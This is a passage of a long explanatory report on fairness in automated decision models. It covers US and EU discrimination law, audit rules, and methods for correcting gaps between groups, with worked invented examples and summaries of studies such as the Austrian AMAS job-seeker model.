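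These rulings establish that the allegations, if true, could amount to violations. Nobody has yet decided whether the tools caused a gap, whether they are job-related, or whether a better alternative exists. The June 2026 opinion may matter less to this case than to others, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address age discrimination claims. If courts adopted the Office's demand for early evidence of causation in race cases, future plaintiffs would face a serious obstacle, because rejected applicants rarely have access to the model or to other applicants' results.

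### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU directives make a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives set no fixed numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

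A decision based on a proxy for a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination, which is lawful only under specific exceptions. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. Using a feature that merely correlates with sex, such as part-time work, normally raises a question of indirect discrimination instead.

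Once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. This includes showing that the rule was necessary, so the employer must address whether there was a less harmful alternative. In the United States, the applicant would have to prove that there was one. But gathering the initial facts can be hard. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, although a judge may take a refusal to disclose into account.

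Coverage also depends on the attribute. EU law prohibits race and sex discrimination at work and in access to services such as loans. The current directives cover discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment and training, though national laws may go further.

### Using the attribute to measure a gap

American employers may ask applicants for their race and sex to monitor hiring, but the federal government is reducing its own monitoring. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that companies report the race and sex of their workers. It had used the data for decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). Employers can still keep such records, but fewer might do so.

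Lenders have less freedom because Regulation B restricts them from asking about race, though it makes an exception for self-tests that check whether they comply with the law. A lender or employer that measures a gap also creates evidence that opponents might use in court, which gives cautious organisations a reason not to measure it.

In the EU, the main restriction comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data. Organisations may process such data only under listed exceptions. One exception is explicit consent, but regulators doubt that job applicants can freely refuse an employer. Sex and age are not special categories, so gaps by either are easier to audit.

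The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk many systems that assess people, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act does not specify a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups.

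Developers may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer does not pass the data to anyone else.
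- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The permission does not oblige anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so it doesn't help a developer who has no such data and no way to collect it. As adopted in 2024, it covers only developers of high-risk systems, not employers who buy them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use them.

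The same proposal postponed the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that they would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, hiring models do not yet have to meet Article 10, but the equality directives and data protection law already apply to them.

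### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless it has had an independent audit within the past year. The audit must measure gaps between groups as impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

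The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which can hide gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics study showed.

Few employers have published audits under New York City's Local Law 144. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that gives a manager's opinion at least as much weight as the tool's score may be exempt.

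Enforcement has been weak as well. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, which they reported in December 2025.

### Using the attribute to train a corrected model

A developer can use race or sex during training, for instance by penalising a model for large gaps between groups, and then leave it out when the model scores people. Two applicants with identical files then get the same score whatever their race or sex. This avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but the developer has still chosen the model partly because of how it affects those groups.

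American courts have not settled whether that choice is lawful. A white or male applicant who fails under the corrected model could argue that race or sex was a motivating factor in its design. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups face no additional burden when they bring disparate treatment claims.

The EU's AI Act explicitly allows the use of sensitive data to correct bias as well as detect it, but this is an exception to data protection rules and does not override the equality directives. Applying one rule to everyone is less likely to count as direct discrimination than applying a different rule to each group, though courts have not yet examined the corrections developers use.

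### Using the attribute to decide about a person

Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991 to stop "race norming", the practice of converting scores into percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. Public employment offices had done this in the 1980s with scores on a general aptitude test. If a raw score of 60 was at the 70th percentile of one group and the 50th of another, the offices reported it to employers as 70 for applicants in the first group and 50 for those in the second.

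The wording appears to cover a modern screening score. An employer that required a score of 60 from group A and 55 from group B would be using different cut-offs, even if this equalised the groups' false negative rates. Reich and Vijaykumar's method, which adjusts scores separately for each group, would face the same objection in American hiring.

The ban does not mention age and does not apply outside employment. Regulation B allows age as a feature in a statistically sound credit score, as long as the lender does not count it against applicants aged 62 or over. It has no similar allowance for race or sex. Until July 2026, lenders had more freedom to run special purpose credit programmes for groups that had difficulty borrowing, but the new rule prohibits some of these programmes.

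EU law also restricts group-specific decisions, even when they improve accuracy. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down a provision that let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics justified it. EU law allows limited positive action. A public employer may prefer a woman to an equally qualified man in a field where women are underrepresented, as long as it considers each candidate individually and does not make the preference automatic. A lower threshold for every woman would probably fail that test, because the employer could select a less qualified woman over a man without considering his circumstances.

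### Whether correcting a gap is itself discrimination

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact law causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. It reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit will check their practices for racial differences in results and change the practices accordingly. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters, on which white candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim.

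The opinion concludes more broadly that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because members of some group will do worse as a result. Under that reasoning, a developer who penalised racial gaps in training could be liable even if the finished model never used race.

*Ricci* does not go that far. The candidates had already taken the exam, and the city threw out the results because of who had passed. The same judgment allows an employer to consider how to design a test, before giving it, so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares several models before using any of them could rely on that passage, but would be in a weaker position if they changed the model after seeing which live applicants it selected. The opinion bases its broader rule partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting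 districts, and on one justice's dissent in a dispute over school admissions, neither of which concerned a private employer's choice of test.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how disparate impact claims work and misreads the statute's text and purpose. In their essay, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they see the doctrine as protection against employment practices that exclude people arbitrarily and without justification. The statute supports them on the important point that a gap alone does not create liability. Employers can defend job-related practices, and Title VII states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

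According to the opinion, the 1978 guidelines make this defence too burdensome, with 34 essential documentation requirements for one type of validation study, so employers find it easier to adjust their decisions by race. The opinion supports this empirical claim mainly with court cases and legal commentary, and gives no figures on how often employers make such adjustments.

The objection is strongest against separate cut-offs for each race, because an applicant can fail with a score that would have passed someone of another race. It is much weaker against the change of label that Obermeyer and colleagues tested. They used race data to show that cost was a faulty label, but the new label ranked every patient by the same measure of illness. A training penalty on gaps between racial groups is harder to classify, because the model applies one formula to everyone, but that formula was chosen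 partly for its racial results.

In *Ricci* the Supreme Court left open whether a legitimate fear of disparate impact liability could ever justify race-based action under the Constitution. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) expects the EEOC to sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid such liability, which would bring the question before the courts.

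## Correcting a model: data, training and thresholds

A developer who finds a gap between groups can change the training data, the way the model learns, or the thresholds that turn scores into decisions. Organisations usually try something simpler first and delete the protected attribute. The options differ in what they require:

| Correction | Retraining the model | Group membership in past records | Group membership of each new person |
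|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | Yes | No | No |
| Reweight the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalise gaps or train against an adversary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set thresholds by group | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters legally as well as practically, since American law bans race- or sex-specific cut-offs on employment tests.

### Deleting the protected attribute

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call removing the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because the remaining features usually contain proxies for the attribute.

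Suppose the invented groups A and B, where 50% and 30% of people warrant investigation, have 1,000 members each. 80% of A and 20% of B live in one district, which has no other connection with the outcome. In that district, 460 of the 1,000 people warrant investigation (400 from A and 60 from B), compared with 340 of the 1,000 elsewhere. A model that uses the district but not the group therefore scores people at 46% inside the district and 34% outside it. The average score is 43.6% in A and 36.4% in B, so this one crude proxy preserves about a third of the original gap. The model is also less accurate about individuals than one that uses the group, because someone from B who lives in the district scores 46% instead of 30%.

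Real files contain many proxies. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, a classifier could identify people's sex almost perfectly from the other columns of an income dataset, and perfectly from chest X-rays. Sometimes designers build in the proxy themselves. Austria's public employment service developed a model called AMAS to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025), one of its features was care obligations, which it counted only for women. Deleting the sex column would leave this feature in place, and in the version for young adults it affects the score five times as much as sex does.

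A developer could also delete the proxies. That works if they carry little other information, but work history and place of residence often predict both the outcome and a person's group.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count more than others. The developer first works out how common each combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, then divides by how common it actually is:

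w = P(group) × P(label)/P(group, label).

Groups A and B each make up half of the 2,000 people, and 40% of everyone warrants investigation.

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, warrants investigation | 500 | 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.80 | 400 |
| A, does not | 500 | 0.5 × 0.6/0.25 = 1.20 | 600 |
| B, warrants investigation | 300 | 0.5 × 0.4/0.15 = 1.33 | 400 |
| B, does not | 700 | 0.5 × 0.6/0.35 = 0.86 | 600 |

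Both weighted base rates are now 40%. During training, the algorithm multiplies each person's prediction error by their weight, so a mistake about someone in B who warrants investigation counts more than the same mistake about someone in A. The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input.

Reweighting completely fixes the district example. After reweighting, 40% of people warrant investigation both inside and outside the district, so the district no longer helps the model predict who does. But reweighting does much less when the groups differ in a feature that really predicts the outcome. Suppose 600 people in A and 200 in B have a previous overpayment on file, and that in both groups 70% of people with an overpayment warrant investigation, compared with 20% of the rest. An ordinary model would score people with an overpayment at 70% and the rest at 20%. A model trained with the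 weights would score them at 66% and 23%. With a threshold of 50%, both models flag the same people, 60% of A and 20% of B. Equal base rates in the training data therefore do not guarantee equal rates of selection.

Other methods in this family alter the records themselves. Some add synthetic records or change labels that look biased. Another, called learning fair representations, describes each person by their resemblance to a few artificial profiles. An algorithm chooses the profiles so that these descriptions preserve information about the person and predict the label, but reveal as little as possible about the person's group.

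Changing the data is popular because it works with any kind of model. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 37.9% of the projects it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub used this approach, most often by resampling. Resampling repeats or drops records, which has much the same effect as weighting them. Amsterdam also reweighted the training data for its welfare model. However, these methods often give no strong guarantee about how much accuracy the final model will lose, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) also found that the benefit of weights chosen by an automated search can depend on the fairness criterion.

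### Penalising gaps during training

A developer who controls the training procedure can include the gap in the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

total cost = prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. The invented tool misjudges 24% of people, and its false positive rates differ by 17 points. Suppose another model misjudges 25% of people and has a gap of five points. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.249 for the tool and 0.253 for the other model, so the algorithm selects the tool. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.257 and 0.255, so it selects the other model. Developers usually train many models with different values of λ and choose among the results. Or they can set a maximum gap, such as five points, and look for the most accurate model that stays within it.

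Many algorithms cannot work with the gap directly, because training relies on small, smooth adjustments and the share of people flagged jumps whenever someone crosses the threshold. The fair logistic regression that Achterhold and colleagues tested therefore limits the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the decision boundary instead. When that covariance is zero, the average distance is the same in both groups. Even then, one group can be flagged far more often if it has many people just above the boundary while the other has a few far above it.

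Adversarial training uses a second model instead of a formula for the gap. It repeats three steps:

1. The main model predicts the label for a batch of people.
2. The adversary tries to guess each person's group from those predictions, and improves by learning from its mistakes.
3. The main model adjusts itself to predict the label better and make the adversary's guesses worse.

If the adversary receives only the predictions, adversarial training pushes the model towards demographic parity, because any difference in predictions between groups helps the adversary predict the group. If it also receives the true label, differences that only reflect the groups' base rates no longer help, and the target becomes equalized odds. The method can fail if the adversary is too weak, since a better one might still identify the group. The two models also have opposing goals, so training may end in a poor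 compromise.

None of these methods is available to an employer that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it.

### Changing thresholds after training

An organisation that has only the scores can still change how it uses them. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.6 approves 70% of creditworthy people in one group and 50% in another. It could lower the threshold for the second group until it also approves 70% of that group's creditworthy people. Hardt and colleagues call this criterion equal opportunity.

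Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because moving a threshold changes both error rates at once. Lowering a group's threshold raises its true positive rate and false positive rate together, along a line called the ROC curve. If two groups have different curves, there may be no useful pair of thresholds that gives them the same two rates. Randomizing some decisions makes more combinations of rates possible. For example, a lender could approve everyone who scores above 0.7, nobody below 0.5, and a random half of those in between. Its error rates would then be halfway between those for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

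The randomized rule of Hardt and colleagues also works for a tool that gives only a yes or no. For each group, it uses a probability α of flagging a person whom the tool flagged, and a probability β of flagging a person whom it did not. The new rates are

new TPR = α × TPR + β × (1 − TPR),

new FPR = α × FPR + β × (1 − FPR).

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the values of α and β in each group that minimise the loss from mistakes while making both rates equal across groups. The solution is exact because the equations are linear.

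If both kinds of mistake count equally, the solution for groups A and B leaves A's decisions unchanged. In B, the agency would cancel 9% of flags at random (α = 0.91) and flag 21% of everyone else at random (β = 0.21). Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates of 30%. Wrong decisions would rise from 480 to 600, and all the additional mistakes would be in B.

The agency needs each person's group, and a sample of past cases with reliable outcomes to calculate the probabilities. It does not need the features or access to the model's workings. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) considers the morality of group thresholds separately from that of randomness. Group thresholds can give two people with the same score different decisions because of their group. A random rule can do this even when both people are in the same group, and the agency then has no explanation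 to give the one who loses.

Newer versions can aim for several criteria at once. Bell and colleagues had shown that it is often possible to select people so that precision and error rates are nearly equal across groups, but not how to find a usable model that does so. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) start from a trained model and work out which pairs of error rates each group could have. They then fix a target for precision, such as 65%, which makes the requirement of nearly equal precision linear. They use linear programming to find the best error rates for that target, and repeat this for other targets. Finally, they mix thresholds at random within each group to reach the chosen rates, changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

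On COMPAS and an American income dataset, the method approximately met demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at once while changing few decisions. This is compatible with the impossibility results because each criterion holds only within a tolerance. Jiang and Dobriban also warn that threshold estimates are very sensitive to noise in small samples, and that a solution may not exist.

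### Measurement error or a real difference

The right correction depends on why the groups' recorded rates differ. In the earlier example of uneven recording, 30% of people in both C and D had committed fraud, but the records showed 24% in C and 15% in D. Reweighting would lower C's rate and raise D's, bringing both to 19.5%. That is below the true rate, but it correctly treats the groups as equal. In A and B, where the difference is real, the same method gives both groups a weighted rate of 40%, which understates the rate in A and overstates it in B.

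Equalizing error rates carries the opposite risk. Even a tool that flagged exactly the right people in C and D would appear to have unequal false positive rates when measured against the records. An agency that adjusted its thresholds to close this gap would replace correct decisions with wrong ones. It might stop flagging guilty people in D, or start flagging innocent people in C.

Hardt and colleagues prove that statistics alone are not always enough to determine which situation applies. They call a test oblivious if it uses only the group, the outcome and the prediction or score, as all the group criteria do. Two situations with different causes can produce identical figures for all of these, so no oblivious test can tell them apart, even though most people would judge one fair and the other unfair. An agency with recorded fraud rates of 24% and 15% therefore needs outside evidence, such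 as thorough investigations of a random sample from each group, before it chooses a correction.

### Austria's job-seeker model

AMAS is a useful test of these methods because a public body intended to use it. The Austrian employment service introduced it in a pilot in 2018. The service would give less support to people with more than a 66% chance of finding work soon, because it assumed they could manage on their own. It would send people with less than a 25% chance of finding work in the long term to outside providers, and give most support to those in between. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. The employment service won its appeal in court, but the authority's further appeal was still pending when the study by Achterhold and colleagues went to press.

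Critics had objected that the main model lowered the scores of women and of people from outside the EU. The study examined the version for young adults, which the researchers reconstructed from published coefficients. They applied it to 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, and counted someone as having found work if they were employed for at least 90 days in the next seven months. They also trained a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features, and corrected it with each family of methods. They could not retrain AMAS, so they could adjust it only after training.

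In the table, a positive gap means a higher rate for women. A false positive is someone the model predicted would find work, and who would therefore have got less support, but who did not find any work.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in share expected to find work | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 19 points | 19 | 19 |
| Logistic regression | 69% | 30 | 40 | 23 |
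| Reweighted | 66% | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Fair representation | 64% | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Fairness constraint | 66% | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| AMAS, equalized odds adjustment | 64% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Logistic regression, equalized odds adjustment | 65% | 3 | −1 | 3 |

Every correction reduced the logistic regression's gaps, and the adjustments after training reduced them most. Another method, which changes only decisions close to the 66% threshold, had no effect because too few people scored near it.

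All the models misclassified more than 30% of job seekers, with or without correction. About two-thirds of the young people did not find work by this definition, so a rule that offered support to everyone would have been about as accurate as AMAS. Half of those who AMAS predicted would find work did not, and it identified only 15% of those who did. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that its predictions are not good enough for practical use.

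Closing the gap also increased a type of error that the accuracy figures don't show separately. After the equalized odds adjustment, the overall share of people without work whom AMAS wrongly expected to find it rose from 7% to 11%. Judging by the published figures, this share fell from about 19% to 14% among women but rose from almost nothing to about 10% among men. These are rough estimates because the test included only about 200 people. In a test of that size, a three-point difference in accuracy amounts to about six people, which is too few to rank the methods.

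It is also uncertain whether the gap needed correcting. In the test data, the share of women who found work was nine points higher than the share of men, and AMAS increased that difference to 19 points. Achterhold and colleagues argue that a model should at least not amplify an existing difference. But they suggest that women may have taken more short-term jobs, in which case even the nine points may overstate how secure their employment was. Caseworkers had also already supported some of these people, so the outcomes do not show who would have found work without support. The study considered only sex and did not examine the criticism about citizenship.

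### Comparisons across datasets

The Austrian result, in which adjustments after training narrowed the gaps most, fits a much larger comparison of methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. They combined four standard kinds of model with five corrections applied before or during training, and tried 50 settings of each combination. They then adjusted the thresholds of the most accurate model on each dataset by group. For any given gap between groups, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others. Methods that changed the training data generally did worst, and one of the better training methods took about ten times as long to run as an uncorrected model.

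*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues instead that corrections during training typically give the best balance between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt trace such findings to two unfair comparisons. Earlier studies often required threshold adjustment to achieve exact equality between groups while allowing other methods a small remaining gap. They also started from models of different quality, so a new method could perform better because its scores were better to begin with. To account for this difference, Cruz and Hardt undid each correction by choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which showed how good the underlying scores were.

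Cruz and Hardt's experiments are the stronger evidence for tabular data and equalized odds. They also have theoretical support, since Hardt and colleagues had proved that threshold adjustment is close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible estimates. The result may not extend to images or text, which the experiments did not cover. Threshold adjustment is also of little use to American employers, who generally may not set thresholds by race or sex and must change the data or training instead.

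### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can shrink because one became better off or because the other became worse off. When the agency equalized the error rates of groups A and B, nobody in A benefited, and 120 more people in B faced an unwarranted investigation. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone.

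The levelling-down objection holds that equality cannot be valuable in itself, because then this change would be an improvement in at least one respect. ECPR, a European association of political scientists, lists three influential replies:

- Egalitarians can accept that levelling down is better in one respect, since this is a modest claim and the change may still be worse overall.
- They can hold that equality is valuable only under certain conditions, for example when it benefits someone.
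- They can argue that the distribution itself affects how well a person's life goes. On this view, an innocent person in A might gain something when they no longer face a higher risk than others.

The reply that levelling down is worse overall depends on giving other values enough weight. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) argues that this leaves equality with very little weight if inequality is measured by adding up the differences between every pair of people. If one person is better off than 1,000 others, taking one unit of wellbeing from that person removes 1,000 units of inequality. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement overall must count a unit of inequality as no more than a thousandth as bad as the loss of a unit of wellbeing. A different measure might avoid this result.

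Hardt and colleagues offer a more practical defence of equalized odds. An agency that must accept the error rates of its worst-predicted group bears the burden of poor predictions, through wasted investigations or bad loans, so it has a reason to collect better information about that group. This is a good argument if better information exists and the agency bears most of the burden. It is weaker in the example, because the 120 people in B bear much of the burden and cannot improve the tool.

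How often levelling down happens depends partly on the data. Studies of image and text models have found that corrections often lowered performance for every group, or hurt the best-off group without helping the worst-off. One explanation is that large models can satisfy a fairness requirement almost perfectly on the training data but not on new cases. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in tabular data. It tested eight corrections on 32 prediction tasks from five datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care, repeating each test 20 times. The group that started with fewer favourable decisions received significantly more of them in 64% of cases and significantly fewer in 3%. The other group received significantly fewer in 52% of cases and significantly more in 7%.

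The averages for the three most widely used methods show how uneven these gains and losses can be. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Method | Favourable decisions, advantaged group | Favourable decisions, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Adversarial training | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
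| Equalized odds adjustment | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |

Adversarial training reduced favourable decisions for the advantaged group much more than it increased them for the disadvantaged group, although Chen and colleagues describe the overall pattern as zero-sum. In four of the 32 tasks, it significantly reduced favourable decisions for the disadvantaged group. Chen and colleagues also count a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because more people get the favourable decision. That is reasonable for release from jail, but a borrower who gets a loan they cannot repay may end up worse off.

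With two attributes, such as race and sex, the most advantaged of the four combined groups usually lost, the least advantaged usually gained, and the second most advantaged gained about as often as it lost. Individual subgroups can do much worse than these averages. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

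Chen and colleagues applied the most effective of the eight corrections only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original decisions for the advantaged group, so that it would lose no favourable decisions. Compared with correcting both groups, this made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in 28 of the 32 tasks, and the disadvantaged group kept its gains. The remaining gap in favourable decisions between the groups was significantly larger in half the tasks, because the advantaged group no longer lost any. The total share of favourable decisions rose by 3.3 percentage points over the uncorrected models, compared with 2.3 points when the correction covered both groups.

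This option suits decisions with no fixed limit, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. An employer with ten interview places cannot use it in the same way, because inviting one more applicant from the disadvantaged group means turning away someone else.

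## How much accuracy a smaller gap costs

Many people who build or buy models assume that a fairer model must be less accurate. The argument is that training searches for the most accurate model available, and a limit on the gap between groups rules some models out. The best remaining model cannot be more accurate than the best of the full set.

Although that reasoning is correct, an organisation may still be able to close a gap without losing accuracy. Its current model may not be the best available, or another model may be just as accurate with a smaller gap. And if the labels are wrong, what looks like a loss of accuracy may be an improvement.

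### When two groups must share one model

Narrowing the gap does reduce accuracy when the features relate to the outcome differently in two groups and one model has to serve both. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study this case in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* and note that American credit law is commonly read as forbidding separate models for each group.

Suppose an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of some feature in a majority group, which makes up 90% of people, and by 1 in the minority group. A linear model shared by both groups can have only one slope. If the average of the feature's square is 1 in each group, a wrong slope adds (slope − true slope)² to a group's average squared error.

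| Slope of the shared model | Added error, majority | Added error, minority | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (most accurate overall) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 (equal errors) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Making the two groups' errors equal nearly triples the average added error. All of the added error comes from using one model for both groups, because a separate model for each would add none.

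Limited data makes the tradeoff worse. Fallah and colleagues prove that estimating the shared model from a sample can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the organisation ends up with a different balance from the one it chose. They advise lenders to collect repayment records from similar numbers of people in each group if the groups differ a lot and applicants' characteristics can't be learned from other sources.

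### Many models with the same accuracy

Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that are equally accurate but decide differently about individuals and groups. The invented tool for groups A and B makes 480 mistakes about 2,000 people and flags 50% of A and 30% of B. Another tool could make the same number of mistakes and flag 40% of each group:

| | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Missed | Share flagged |
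|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool, group A | 350 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| Current tool, group B | 210 | 90 | 90 | 30% |
| Alternative, group A | 350 | 50 | 150 | 40% |
| Alternative, group B | 210 | 190 | 90 | 40% |

In real models, the gap in approval rates can be narrowed with little loss of accuracy because many decisions are close calls. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying, approving them is a mistake 48% of the time and refusing them 52% of the time. Refusing 100 such applicants in a group of 1,000 instead of approving them adds only four expected mistakes but lowers the group's approval rate by ten percentage points.

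*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the fairest set of decisions within a given loss of accuracy. For a person whose probability of the outcome is p, reversing the most accurate decision adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes. Among the reversals that narrow the gap, the method starts with those that add the fewest expected mistakes, and it stops when the gap closes or the loss of accuracy reaches the limit. Removing the gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German credit data and on health data, and by slightly more than two points on American income data.

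These figures are optimistic because Dai and colleagues treat any list of decisions as a model, including lists that no ordinary training method could produce. They also had to estimate each person's probability.

However, ordinary training also produces a wide range of gaps. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained standard models thousands of times on income, employment and mortgage data, changing only random elements such as the choice of training records. Across the retrained models, the gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points from lowest to highest, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five. Each experiment used only 3,000 records, and they expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

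### When an equally useful model with no gap exists

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out exactly when a classifier has an alternative that is at least as useful and selects both groups at the same rate. They define utility as

U = TPR − λ × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates for everyone combined, and λ is the weight on mistaken flags. With λ = 1, a perfect classifier scores 1. The invented tool finds 560 of the 800 people who warrant investigation and flags 240 of the 1,200 who do not, so it scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

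The proof starts from the perfect classifier, which flags 500 people in A and 300 in B. Its gap equals the 20-point difference in base rates. There are two sensible ways to close it:

- Stop flagging 200 people in A who warrant investigation. TPR falls by 200/800, and utility drops to 0.75.
- Start flagging 200 people in B who do not. FPR rises by 200/1,200, and utility drops to 0.833.

The second way costs less, so 0.833 is the highest utility any classifier without a gap can reach. In general, if group A has the higher base rate, the threshold is

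U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λ × n_B/n₋) × (p_A − p_B),

where n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome, and p_A and p_B are the base rates. A classifier has an equally useful alternative with no gap if and only if its own utility is at most U*. The invented tool, at 0.50, is far below the threshold. A classifier that scored 0.90 would be above it, and its best alternative would still have a gap of eight points.

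Only very accurate classifiers exceed the threshold. COMPAS has a utility of about 0.30 on ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants, where the threshold is about 0.91. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a company can't defend a gap in selection rates merely by pointing out that base rates differ.

But the proof assumes that whoever makes the changes knows everyone's true outcome. The alternative tool in the table above drops 100 mistaken flags in A, but the agency does not know which flags are mistaken. If it dropped 100 flags in A at random and added 100 in B at random, it would lose 70 correct flags in A and gain only about 13 in B. Utility would fall from 0.50 to 0.38, and mistakes would rise from 480 to about 594. A good score would let the agency choose borderline cases and lose less utility. The theorem shows that an equally useful alternative exists, but there may be no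 training method that can find it.

The alternative is also worse for group B, where mistakes rise from 180 to 280. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a less discriminatory alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, so this one would not qualify.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

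A developer can look for a model with a smaller gap by training many models and comparing their gaps as well as their accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) suggests varying the features, the treatment of missing data and the training settings, then choosing the model with the smallest gap among those of similar accuracy. Developers already train many versions to improve accuracy, so comparing their gaps too is fairly easy. An independent monitor did this for Upstart, an online lender. The monitor did not explore every stage of development, but it found models that had less disparate impact and performed comparably.

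People outside the company have a harder time finding an alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward methods require the trained model or much of its training data.

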